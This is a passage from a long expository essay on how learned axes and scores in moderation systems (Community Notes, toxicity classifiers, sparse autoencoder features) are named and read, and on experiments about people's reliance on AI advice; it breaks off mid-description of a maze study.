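Disagreement is much more common on some subjects than others. In the month before the 2024 US presidential election and the week after it, 6.9% of US notes about the election reached helpful status, compared with 14.7% of all US notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a smaller gap in the same direction in each of the British, French and German elections they studied. Among US notes about scams and impersonation, 39% reached helpful status.

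They conclude that the system under-moderates polarising content by design, whether or not the notes are accurate. The mechanism certainly allows this, but it is harder to tell from these figures how much accurate material it withholds, because election notes may also be worse on average. The word "opinion" is unusually rare in helpful notes in the US, Britain and France, so some of the withheld notes were probably arguments with the post rather than corrections. A moderator could reasonably treat a high score as evidence that people who usually disagree found a note useful, but it would be a mistake to treat a low score as evidence that the note is wrong.

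### Why the axis has no name of its own

The model learns its axis from the ratings alone, so the axis has no built-in direction. Flipping the sign of every factor leaves the product of any rater's factor and any note's factor unchanged. For example, a rater at +1 and a note at 0.4 move to −1 and −0.4, and their product is still 0.4. The squared factors do not change either, so the loss is the same. A claim such as "positive means right-wing" can therefore be true of one fit and false of another with the same loss.

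Two axes allow more freedom, because the model multiplies the positions axis by axis and adds the results. For a rater at (1, 0) and a note at (0.3, 0.4), this gives 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.3. Rotating the whole map by 45 degrees moves the rater to about (0.71, 0.71) and the note to about (−0.07, 0.49), but the sum is still 0.3. Rotation by any angle leaves the sum unchanged for every rater and every note. Yet somebody reading the coordinates would conclude before the 45-degree rotation that this rater's opinions had nothing to do with the second axis, and after it that they involved both axes equally.

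Analysts therefore need a convention for choosing the angle. Andreou and Sirivianos point the first axis in the direction along which notes differ most. This direction is stable, typically moving by only about 0.14 degrees when they resampled the notes 400 times. But it is still chosen by convention, and it need not match any idea that people have a word for.

The raters who supply most of the data also have the most influence on where the axes fall. In the ratings that Andreou and Sirivianos used, the busiest 1% of raters cast 23% of all ratings and the busiest 10% cast 62%. An axis may describe disagreements among these frequent raters better than disagreements among X's users in general.

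### Naming an axis from outside

The quickest way to name an axis is to look at the items at its ends. On the first axis in Andreou and Sirivianos, notes about immigration, elections and climate are spread most widely, while notes about scams and cryptocurrency stay closer to the middle, so the axis looks like political left and right. The fit is loose, because on average notes about guns and about Israel and Gaza fall on the opposite side from notes about COVID, climate and immigration, which is not a familiar political division. People who look for a theme in a list of extreme items will usually find one, so a name chosen this way needs to be checked against other evidence.

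Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran such a check on X's single axis. They refitted the model to 133 million ratings submitted up to March 2025. X does not link raters to their accounts, so the researchers could not look up the raters' politics and instead used the politics of the people whose posts had notes attached. They estimated each post author's political position from the members of parliament the author followed, using a survey in which experts had rated the parties. Then they tested whether that position predicted the sign of the factor on notes under the author's posts.

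In the United States, note factors tracked left–right politics. Notes under posts by Republican members of Congress had negative factors 95.0% of the time, and those under posts by Democrats had positive factors 94.6% of the time. Given one American author whose note had a positive factor and another whose note had a negative one, their left–right positions put them in the correct order 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across 13 countries, the main line of division among politicians' followers gave the correct order 81% of the time on average, ranging from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland.

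That main line of division is not left against right in every country. The experts had also rated how strongly each party criticises elites and institutions, and in Japan and Brazil the Community Notes axis tilts noticeably towards this anti-elite scale. In Poland, the outside left-right scale mostly concerned economic questions, and accounts whose profiles sounded right-wing tended to fall on its left, because the country's largest right-wing party at the time favoured some left-wing economic policies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's conclusion still holds, because it depends on the two lines matching and not on which end is which, but a moderator who took "left" on that scale to mean left-wing would have been misled.

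A label that fits an axis in one country can also be wrong in another. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) placed politicians and the people who retweeted them on a single axis in several countries. The axis ran from left to right everywhere except Germany, where the governing parties were on one side and most supporters of both the Left party and the far-right Alternative for Germany were on the other. For convenience, the paper calls everyone above zero "the ideological right" and warns that it uses the terms loosely, but a reader who missed the warning would place the Left party, Germany's most left-wing party, on the right.

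### Positions that move

A rater's position can change over time, though even a well-chosen name for the axis can suggest a fixed trait, like party membership. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared positions before and after X switched from majority voting to the present kind of model in early 2022. Raters became less clearly divided into two camps, and the change also appeared among those who took part in both periods. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, but the hostility was less closely tied to which camp they belonged to.

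Later that year, X began to base the right to write notes on whether a person's past ratings had matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* reports that raters in the smaller camp then moved towards the middle, from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41, and that the camp's share of raters fell from 42% to 36%. The paper interprets this as strategic conformity. Elon Musk took over the company in the same months, so the new rule may not be the only cause. However, people who were active before the rule shifted more than those who joined afterwards.

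If the interpretation is right, a person's position on the axis shows how they rate under a particular set of incentives. Bertani and colleagues warn against reading it as a direct measure of political ideology, and their evidence alone seems to justify the warning.

### Is one axis enough?

X uses a single axis to avoid overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data that do not recur. Its documentation says X expects to add axes as the data grow. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether there are now enough data to add them. Their main analysis covers 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, from X's public release of June 14, 2026.

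To test whether a second axis improved the model, they hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. They could not rely on how much variation each axis accounted for, because two axes fitted to randomly shuffled ratings each accounted for half of the variation. The full comparison used 55.7 million ratings from July, a smaller set because X's release had shrunk by then. The typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. An earlier run on the June ratings, with at most two axes, showed a similar improvement from the second. With shuffled ratings, adding two axes did not reduce the error.

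There is good evidence for a second axis and very little for a third. The right name for the second is less certain. Notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest from its centre, while notes about immigration, which sharply divide the political camps, lie near it. Andreou and Sirivianos read the axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Active raters form two camps on the political axis but spread out continuously along this one.

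The second axis appears to capture more than whether a note is about COVID or Ukraine. People's ratings on unrelated subjects evidently help predict how they will judge notes on those topics, beyond what the main political division predicts. To test this, the researchers removed both topics and learned the raters' positions from notes on eight others. They froze those positions, used half of the COVID ratings to place the COVID notes, and predicted the other half. They then did the same for Ukraine. The second axis reduced the prediction error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the political axis did in either case. When they shuffled the raters' positions on the second axis, the improvement vanished.

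As Andreou and Sirivianos stress, this still does not establish that the information concerns trust in institutions. The study did not measure raters' trust in anything. The second axis learned from the eight topics correlates only weakly with the second axis of the main analysis (0.26), and just as strongly with the first (−0.26). This is partly because the two axes in the smaller fit were nearly equal in strength, which leaves the angle of rotation between one axis convention and another poorly determined. Leniency would also carry over from topic to topic, as would a tendency for people at both political extremes to rate alike. Together these two account for about 10% of the variation in active raters' positions on the second axis, and the regional and language groups that X assigns account for about 7%.

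Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding about Japan and Brazil gives the label some outside support. If X compresses two kinds of disagreement into one number, that number should sometimes tilt towards attitudes to elites, as it does in those two countries. A more direct test would combine the two studies to check whether the anti-elite positions of post authors predict the second factor of the notes under their posts. The studies are otherwise compatible, since one shows that X's axis follows the largest division in each country and the other shows that a second division remains.

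### What gets lost on a single axis

The second axis matters for publication. Andreou and Sirivianos took notes with at least 100 ratings and kept the 20% that divided raters least along political lines. They sorted these by distance from the centre of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the 20% closest to the centre and 11.7% of the 20% furthest away. The minimum of 100 ratings matters because notes far from the centre attract fewer ratings, which would lower their chances of publication anyway. Without the minimum, the figures are 45.8% and 2.7%.

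Under the same rule, X would still reject the missing notes if it added a second axis, because their intercepts were low in both the one-axis and the two-axis fits. Some of these notes may simply be less helpful.

A model with only a political axis loses the pattern of support for a note. Imagine ten left-wing and ten right-wing raters. In each group, the five who trust health agencies call a note helpful and the five who do not call it unhelpful. Both political camps split evenly, so the model cannot distinguish this note from a mediocre one that people liked or disliked more or less at random. A model with two axes can record who supported it. X could use that information to require agreement across both divisions, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either of them, which would be more lenient. Andreou and Sirivianos rightly leave the choice open, since rating data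 cannot settle which disagreements a note ought to bridge.

### A forum that does not know its own axis

On X, everyone expected the axis to separate left from right. Members of a discussion forum where people vote on each other's comments once considered applying a simple version of the algorithm to their own forum, without that expectation. One member proposed counting the votes from each side of the axis separately, as orange and blue, and ranking comments by the smaller count. A comment with 40 orange votes and 2 blue votes would then rank below one with 10 orange and 8 blue.

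The ranking would work even if nobody knew what orange and blue stood for. People need a name only to explain the result, for instance to a member who asks why a comment with 42 votes ranks below one with 18.

Another member was more curious about what the largest axis would turn out to be, and said they had very little idea. A third doubted that the question meant much, since the method always produces some axis and people can interpret it as they like. The second member thought there was about a 70% chance that the axis would have a reasonably clear meaning, though a less obvious one than left and right on Twitter.

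The doubter had a point, because even shuffled ratings from Community Notes yield an axis. The forum could check whether its own axis predicts votes it had held back. To name the axis, members could read the comments at each end, agree on a description such as "prefers formal arguments to personal experience", and use it to guess where a fresh batch of comments would fall before looking. If their guesses were no better than chance, they would be wiser to stay with orange and blue. Good guesses would not show whether other people understand the name as the members meant it.

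### Toxicity scores and the people behind the labels

A toxicity classifier's score also depends on who did the rating, though it has no hidden axis of this kind. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The 16,221 raters were American adults recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site. They rated how toxic each comment was and chose whether a site should allow it, remove it or decide by context. About five people rated each comment, so Chen and Lee could compare how different groups judged the same comments.

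After adjustment for age, education and politics, women had a 33% probability of wanting a comment removed, compared with 30% for men. The probability was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. It was 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 31% for others.

Women and Asian respondents wanted more removals but did not rate the comments as more toxic. Asking people "is this toxic?" therefore produces different labels from asking "should this come down?", and a model trained on answers to one question will predict answers to the other somewhat inaccurately. For a moderator deciding on removal, a toxicity score is less relevant than a score trained on answers to the second question.

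Most of these gaps are only a few percentage points, but they can matter when opinion on a comment is closely divided. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men would remove a comment. If men supply 80% of the labels, 44% of labels will favour removal. If women supply 80%, the figure is 56%. A model trained on the majority verdict would learn to keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, though each model could be perfectly calibrated against its own raters.

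Chen and Lee simulated the effect on users by drawing teams of 20 moderators from their respondents. For each comment, they picked at random one team member who had rated it and let that person's answer decide whether to remove it. They then measured how much this reduced the toxicity that women and men perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With a team that matched the US population, the reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With a team that matched the age, sex and education of Reddit moderators, who are mostly men, it was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

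Matching the team to the population did not help everyone equally. Black respondents had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, under all four realistic team compositions that Chen and Lee tried. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents did as well as others only when they made up about 40% of the team, or about 70% when a majority of five moderators decided each case. A small group whose standards differ from the majority's will usually be outvoted, even on a perfectly representative team.

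The simulation leaves out written rules, training and appeals, which would probably narrow the differences between real moderators. The comments also came from a collection that deliberately over-represents disputed cases, so the percentages do not describe any actual site. However, the dependence on raters is already present without the simulation, in the answers that different groups gave about identical comments.

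Unlike the Community Notes model, a classifier trained on average labels keeps no record of who gave them. Developers can avoid this loss with jury learning, a method Chen and Lee point to, which at least makes the choice of raters visible. The operator of a site specifies which groups the classifier should reflect and in what proportions, and can see how a different mixture would change the result.

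## Studies of labels: whether people read an axis or a score as intended

A label on an axis or a score works if a person who has read it can predict where a new item will fall. It can fail because the axis has no theme that people recognise, or because the axis has such a theme but the label doesn't describe it.

### The intrusion test

Researchers can test whether there is a theme without naming it. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised such a test for topic models, which group words that tend to appear in the same documents. Each topic is only a list of words with probabilities and, like the axes of Community Notes, comes without a name.

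In the word-intrusion test, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the five real words have nothing obvious in common, people have to guess and are right about one time in six. A companion test, topic intrusion, checks the topics the model assigns to individual documents. People see the start of a document and four topics, three of them assigned by the model, and choose the one that does not belong.

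Chang and colleagues gave both tests to paid crowd workers, using topics from 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Of the three kinds of model they compared, the correlated topic model was usually best at predicting the words of unseen documents, but people found its topics the hardest to read. Even the model that did best on word intrusion produced some odd topics. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the intruder.

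The test may explain part of the result, because the correlated topic model learns topics that resemble each other, and an intruder from a similar topic is harder to spot. Still, the finding is a reason for caution when choosing the number of axes by prediction error, as Andreou and Sirivianos did for Community Notes. Their second axis clearly improves the predictions, but a moderator might not be able to make sense of it.

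### Later versions of the test

*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) repeated the word test on specialist material, using topics from eight philosophy of science journals and philosophy students as judges. The students' results did not always agree with coherence, an easily computed measure of how closely a topic's top words are related. A forum with its own jargon is specialist material too, so it would be wise to test labels on its own members.

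The same study added a word-mixing test, in which people see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. This test is useful for checking whether an axis combines two things.

Recent work has applied the intrusion test to sparse autoencoders. Many models represent each item as a short list of numbers, each of which helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts this list into a much longer one in which only a few entries, called features, are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single idea.

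Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used short passages of text instead of single words. Four of the five passages activated a feature of a small language model, and the fifth, the intruder, did not. The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features and found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Accuracy rose to 78% for the passages that activated a feature most strongly. The features had no names, so the researchers could often tell what a feature responds to from examples alone.

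Researchers increasingly give the test to language models instead of people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated closely with the human scores (0.85) but were mostly lower. *S2WTM* (2025), which introduces a new topic model, uses GPT-4 as the judge. Using a model as the judge is cheap, but a topic that GPT-4 can interpret may still confuse a volunteer.

The intruder also has to lack the feature being tested. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model of protein structure, reports that the feature was active in the intruder in 329 of 5,640 trials. For one feature this happened in 22 of 24 trials, and its verdict changed when the researchers counted only the other two. A forum would make the same mistake if it chose an intruder comment that lay near the end of the axis it was testing.

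### Letting a language model choose the name

Automatic naming usually begins with examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, shows a language model ten documents that activate a feature and ten that do not, and asks it what sets them apart. In a proper test of the name, a judge, often another language model, uses it to predict which new items will activate the feature.

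Researchers have tried this on recommender systems, some of which, like the Community Notes model, multiply a person's position by an item's. In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) expanded the 64 numbers that represented each user into 1,024 features, with eight active at a time. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, named each feature based on five cases in which the feature was strongly active. It then used the name to predict whether the feature would be active in ten new cases. The feature was strongly active in five of these and inactive in the other five.

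For one recommender trained on Amazon grocery data, 110 of 1,009 names for sparse features (11%) led to at least eight correct predictions out of ten. When Llama named the original numbers directly, 5 of 64 names (8%) did so. Across four recommenders and four datasets, 9% to 23% of the names for sparse features met this threshold.

Most names therefore failed, and some of the others may have passed by luck. A judge guessing at random would get at least eight out of ten right 5.5% of the time, so about 55 of the 1,009 names would pass. But most features in the grocery data scored above 0.6, and a stronger language model would probably write better names and judge them more accurately.

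Three experts later gave 100 of the names an average rating of 3.89 out of 4 for relevance. However, they rated only names that had already passed, and they saw each name next to the items it described. Agreeing that a name suits the items in view is much easier than predicting new items from it.

One published example comes from a recommender trained on Yelp reviews. A feature was active for three restaurants, Talula's Garden, Parc and Suraya, and Llama labelled it as fine dining restaurants with French-inspired cuisine and a focus on wine. All three are in Philadelphia, and a simpler method based on word counts did pick out the city. One could test which label is better by checking whether the feature is active for French restaurants in Nashville or for taco bars in Philadelphia.

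Names also tend to fit the extreme items best. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, had GPT-4.5 name features and compared the names with genre tags. In one music recommender, the ten artists that most strongly activated the "Country" feature all had a matching tag, but only 40% of the top 50 did, so the name fitted 10 of the next 40. Missing tags may explain some of the drop. By contrast, in one film recommender, "Comedy" and "Horror" fitted all of the top 50 films. But moderators deal mostly with ordinary items, and checking the top ten gives little evidence that a name fits those.

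A label also depends on the instructions given to the language model. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to name 50 features of a recommender for Amazon fashion products. The first 22 mostly received broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which fit almost everything on a fashion site. The prompt allowed "No clear concept" only as a last resort, and it required a more specific subtype whenever a label resembled an earlier one. Such instructions are likely to make a language model produce different names even for features that hardly differ.

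Alfasi and colleagues changed the features and measured the effect, but they did not test the names on held-out items. When they multiplied six features associated with women's products by 1.5, the share of women's products among the recommendations rose from 53% to 54%. Halving the features lowered it to 52%. Both shifts were in the direction the names implied, but each was only one percentage point.

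The words that moderators most want may be the hardest to match to a feature. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) labelled the features of film recommenders with tags that users had written. Tags for people and characters, such as Quentin Tarantino and James Bond, matched distinctive sets of features, while "boring" was among the least distinctive tags. Viewers judge films "boring" for many different reasons, and the same is presumably true of judging content "low quality".

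It may help to decide what the labels are for before looking for features. In *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* (Xie, Khot and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes properties relevant to a stated goal, and a statistical model groups those that occur together. People preferred the resulting factors 1.8 times as often as those of the best alternative, though a preference is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

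### When a confident name covers a mixture

Suppose a forum's most frequent voters like long technical comments. Because they cast most of the votes, the main axis runs from comments they like to comments they don't. Somebody reads the top twenty, finds them careful and well sourced, and names the axis "quality". The bottom contains careless comments, but also good ones by newcomers on subjects that bore the frequent voters. A moderator who sees one of these good comments labelled "low quality" has a reason to remove it, whereas the label "unpopular with frequent voters" would give the moderator a reason to read it.

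This is a realistic danger for any score learned from votes, because a small minority of users may cast most of the votes, as on Community Notes. In each of their datasets, Arviv and colleagues found a feature that was active mainly for popular items, whatever their genre. They could recognise it because they knew how popular each item was.

A good way to test an axis's name is to find pairs of items that a rival name would rank differently. If the axis measures quality, a well-argued comment on a dull subject should score above a popular one-line joke. If it measures what frequent voters like, the joke should score higher. A few dozen such pairs would be more informative than rereading the top twenty items, which fit both names.

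If neither name fits better, the axis is probably a mixture. *Interpreting and Labeling Factors*, a guide to the ackwards statistics package for questionnaire data, recommends naming a broad factor for the blend and not for one of its parts. The guide's own example code swaps two names. It attaches "Neuroticism" to a factor defined by items such as "Make friends easily" and "Don't talk a lot", and "Extraversion" to one about mood swings and anger. The software then prints the wrong names in every later table. Anyone who used them to place a new questionnaire item would notice the mistake at once.

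### Ways to show an axis or a score

The table shows how a forum might present one comment's position on an axis that runs from personal experience to formal argument.

| Design | What the moderator sees | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| One name | "Formality: high" | Taking the name as the whole meaning of the axis |
| Named poles | "Closer to formal argument than to personal experience" | Assuming that no comment can be both |
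| Examples | Three comments from each end | Noticing an accidental similarity, such as a shared subject |
| Number | 0.6 | Reading it as 60% |
| Verbal tier | "Fairly formal" | Drawing the line in a different place from other readers |
| Colour | An orange mark | Reading a position as a warning |

Naming both ends of a learned axis is usually safer than giving it a single name, because the axis's direction is arbitrary. In the ackwards example, the items about mood swings and anger have negative weights, so people with high scores on that factor are calm. The name "Neuroticism" is correct, but it would mislead a reader who assumed that a high score meant more neuroticism. Labeling the low end "moody" and the high end "calm" would prevent this mistake.

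Showing people examples avoids the need to find the right words for a label. People given the same examples often choose different words. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) showed people keywords and seven documents from a topic and asked them to name it. For one topic in a collection of US bills, the names included "Individual Protection Laws" and "Proposed employee protections". A reader who saw only the first name would include bills that the second leaves out.

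The participants then judged how well seven new documents fitted the category they had named. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between them was 0.55 to 0.71 for Wikipedia articles, depending on the model, but only 0.31 to 0.37 for the bills, which are more specialist material. It reached 0.80 for categories based on Wikipedia's own labels, so the task was clear enough and the disagreement came mainly from the learned topics.

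A number preserves more detail than a name, but moderators need a reference point to interpret it. A position of 0.6 means little to a moderator who doesn't know whether most comments lie between −0.1 and 0.1 or between −1 and 1. A percentile provides that reference point, as in "further towards formal argument than 90% of comments". For a score that estimates the chance of a violation, the useful number is the share of similar items that turned out to break the rules.

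People can misread words for probability even when an organisation defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, many people who read sentences from the panel's reports took the phrase to mean a probability well below that, even with the definitions available. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numeric range.

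A range helps only if it is correct for the items it describes. According to Halfaker and Geiger's figures, about one in five Wikipedia edits flagged at a threshold of 0.3 is damaging, so it would be wrong to label such an edit "likely damaging". Stating the proportion would be clearer and accurate. Reddit's account tiers are ordered from "Highest" to "Lowest" but give no quantities, so a moderator cannot tell from "Lowest" whether most of those accounts post spam or only a few do.

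Readers take in colour quickly, but it conveys little detail. Red and green suggest a verdict, and some colour-blind readers cannot tell them apart. The forum members who proposed calling the two sides of their axis orange and blue avoided both problems, but those names don't indicate what the sides have in common.

### An experiment with moderators

None of these label studies asked moderators to read a learned axis. The judges were crowd workers, students, recommendation experts, language models and the researchers themselves. The procedure of Hoyle and colleagues could be adapted for moderators, but it would need to give them names written by other people, since those are what they usually have to use. Hoyle's participants applied names they had written themselves.

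A forum or a researcher could recruit 250 moderators and randomly assign them to five groups. One group would see only the numbers for a few comments already on the axis. The other four would see, respectively, a single name for the axis, names for its two poles, three example comments from each end, or both the pole names and the examples. Each moderator would then see 40 pairs of new comments and judge which comment in each pair the model places further towards a given end. The pairs should cover the whole range of the axis and include some on which rival names for the axis imply different answers. If moderators' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, groups of 50 would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six points between two designs.

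The experiment should cover several axes, since a result from one might depend on a label that happened to work well. One axis should be computed from shuffled votes and labeled in the same way as the rest. No label can help anyone predict positions on that axis, so if moderators report that they understand it, their reports about the real axes deserve little weight.

A second stage could measure the harm done by an axis name that claims too much. Two groups of moderators, assigned at random, would see the same comments at the same positions and decide which to remove. The axis would be called "quality" for one group and "liked by frequent voters" for the other. Any difference in removals beyond chance would be due to the name.

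## Experiments on other decision tasks: explanations, confidence and reliance

Researchers have tested explanations and confidence displays mostly on tasks very different from moderation, such as pricing apartments, answering exam questions and solving mazes. These tasks have a known right answer, so researchers can count how often people accept bad advice. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) note in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that other studies have found the opposite, "algorithm aversion", in which people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

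### Showing people the whole model

Rudin proposes using models simple enough to read instead of black boxes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how such models affect their users. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test apartments. Some people saw the model's formula, which in the two-fact version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predicted price.

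In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula that used two facts were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had evidently understood it. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black-box model that used eight facts. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better to copy the model's prices than to adjust them.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large error. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price. The formula showed the reason for the error, but people who could see it corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

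In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. The researchers suspected that all the figures had been distracting people from the apartment. They tested this on another 800 people by warning some of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those shown the formula were again worse at correcting the error than those shown a black box. The warning essentially removed that difference and led people to correct the price more.

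The helpful warning was about the apartment and did not explain how the model worked. A moderation tool could similarly warn that a post is mostly a quotation, or that it is in a language that was rare in the model's training data.

### Explanations compared with a confidence figure

Researchers in many early studies credited explanations with making people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them spot mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 30 questions and the AI is right on 25 of them. If the person is persuaded to switch to the AI's answer on six of these at random, this will on average correct five answers and spoil one. If the AI is right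 on only 15 of the 30, switching six will on average correct three and spoil three.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer questions from the US law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law-school questions.

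The AI's answer and confidence figure helped people even without an explanation. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%, but people who saw the AI's answer and confidence figure scored 89%, or 88% with highlights added. No explanation, even one written by a researcher, significantly improved on the confidence figure in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations slightly improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes for themselves.

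Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. They then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks rather than creative tasks such as writing. Combinations tended to do well when the people were better than the AI, and badly when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. A moderator who is more accurate than the score therefore probably gains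 more from seeing it than one who is less accurate.

### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

A confidence figure can help people see when to rely on a model even if it doesn't improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to guess whether adults in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Half were told how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. This group used the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the other half relied on it about equally at every confidence level.

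The confidence figure did not improve accuracy, however. People working alone scored about 65% and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. When the model's confidence was barely above 50%, they had no better answer to use instead. A moderator might have one, because the surrounding thread can make clear what a model reading only the comment would struggle to judge. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants such an advantage by hiding marital status from one version of the model and telling them so. This did not significantly change how much participants relied on the model, which was reasonable because the two versions were almost equally accurate.

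A second experiment replaced the confidence figure with a chart showing how much each fact contributed to the prediction. The chart had no detectable effect on reliance or accuracy, but only nine people saw it, so this is weak evidence against explanations.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a later experiment in which people made better final decisions when a model was presented as more confident than it was. This could happen if people otherwise gave its advice too little weight. A site would still be unwise to inflate its scores, because moderators need accurate probabilities to judge whether the risk of a wrong removal is worth taking.

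### When more detail lowers trust

People may react differently to detail about a system when it has just disappointed them. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 learners on an online course whose classmates graded their essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to account for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Some learners saw only their final grade, some also read how the adjustment worked, and some read that explanation and saw the original grades and the adjustments.

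Among learners whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves, average trust on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.02 with no explanation, 3.72 with the description and 2.77 with all the detail. The original grades may have confused these learners or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result. Among the other learners, the amount of information made no clear difference to trust.

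The experiment divided only 103 people into six groups, so the idea of a best amount of detail is no more than a plausible suggestion. Kizilcec also measured trust by questionnaire and did not measure what the learners did. A learner with a disappointing grade is more like a user whose post has been removed than like a moderator, so the experiment may be a better guide to writing removal notices than to designing a review queue.

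### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead form a general idea of how good the AI is. They tried to interrupt this habit with "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people stop and think. They showed 199 crowd workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

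In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. In the ordinary designs, they saw the advice and its explanation immediately. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

| Design | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
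| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because they were also less accurate when the AI was right, by about five percentage points judging from the figures.

People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse on the questions the AI got wrong, so a satisfaction survey could favour the wrong design. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more on the full task, which included choosing a good replacement. On the AI's mistakes, their success rose from 2% to 11%. The others' rise, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant.

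A patroller who checks ten edits a minute spends six seconds on each, so the 30-second delay would reduce the rate to fewer than two a minute. Answering before seeing the score would add less time, since the patroller has to read the edit anyway, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs. But this would work only if the tool hid the score until the patroller had answered.

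### When an explanation is cheap enough to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reconciles many of these results by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of catching a mistake. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task again.

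They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

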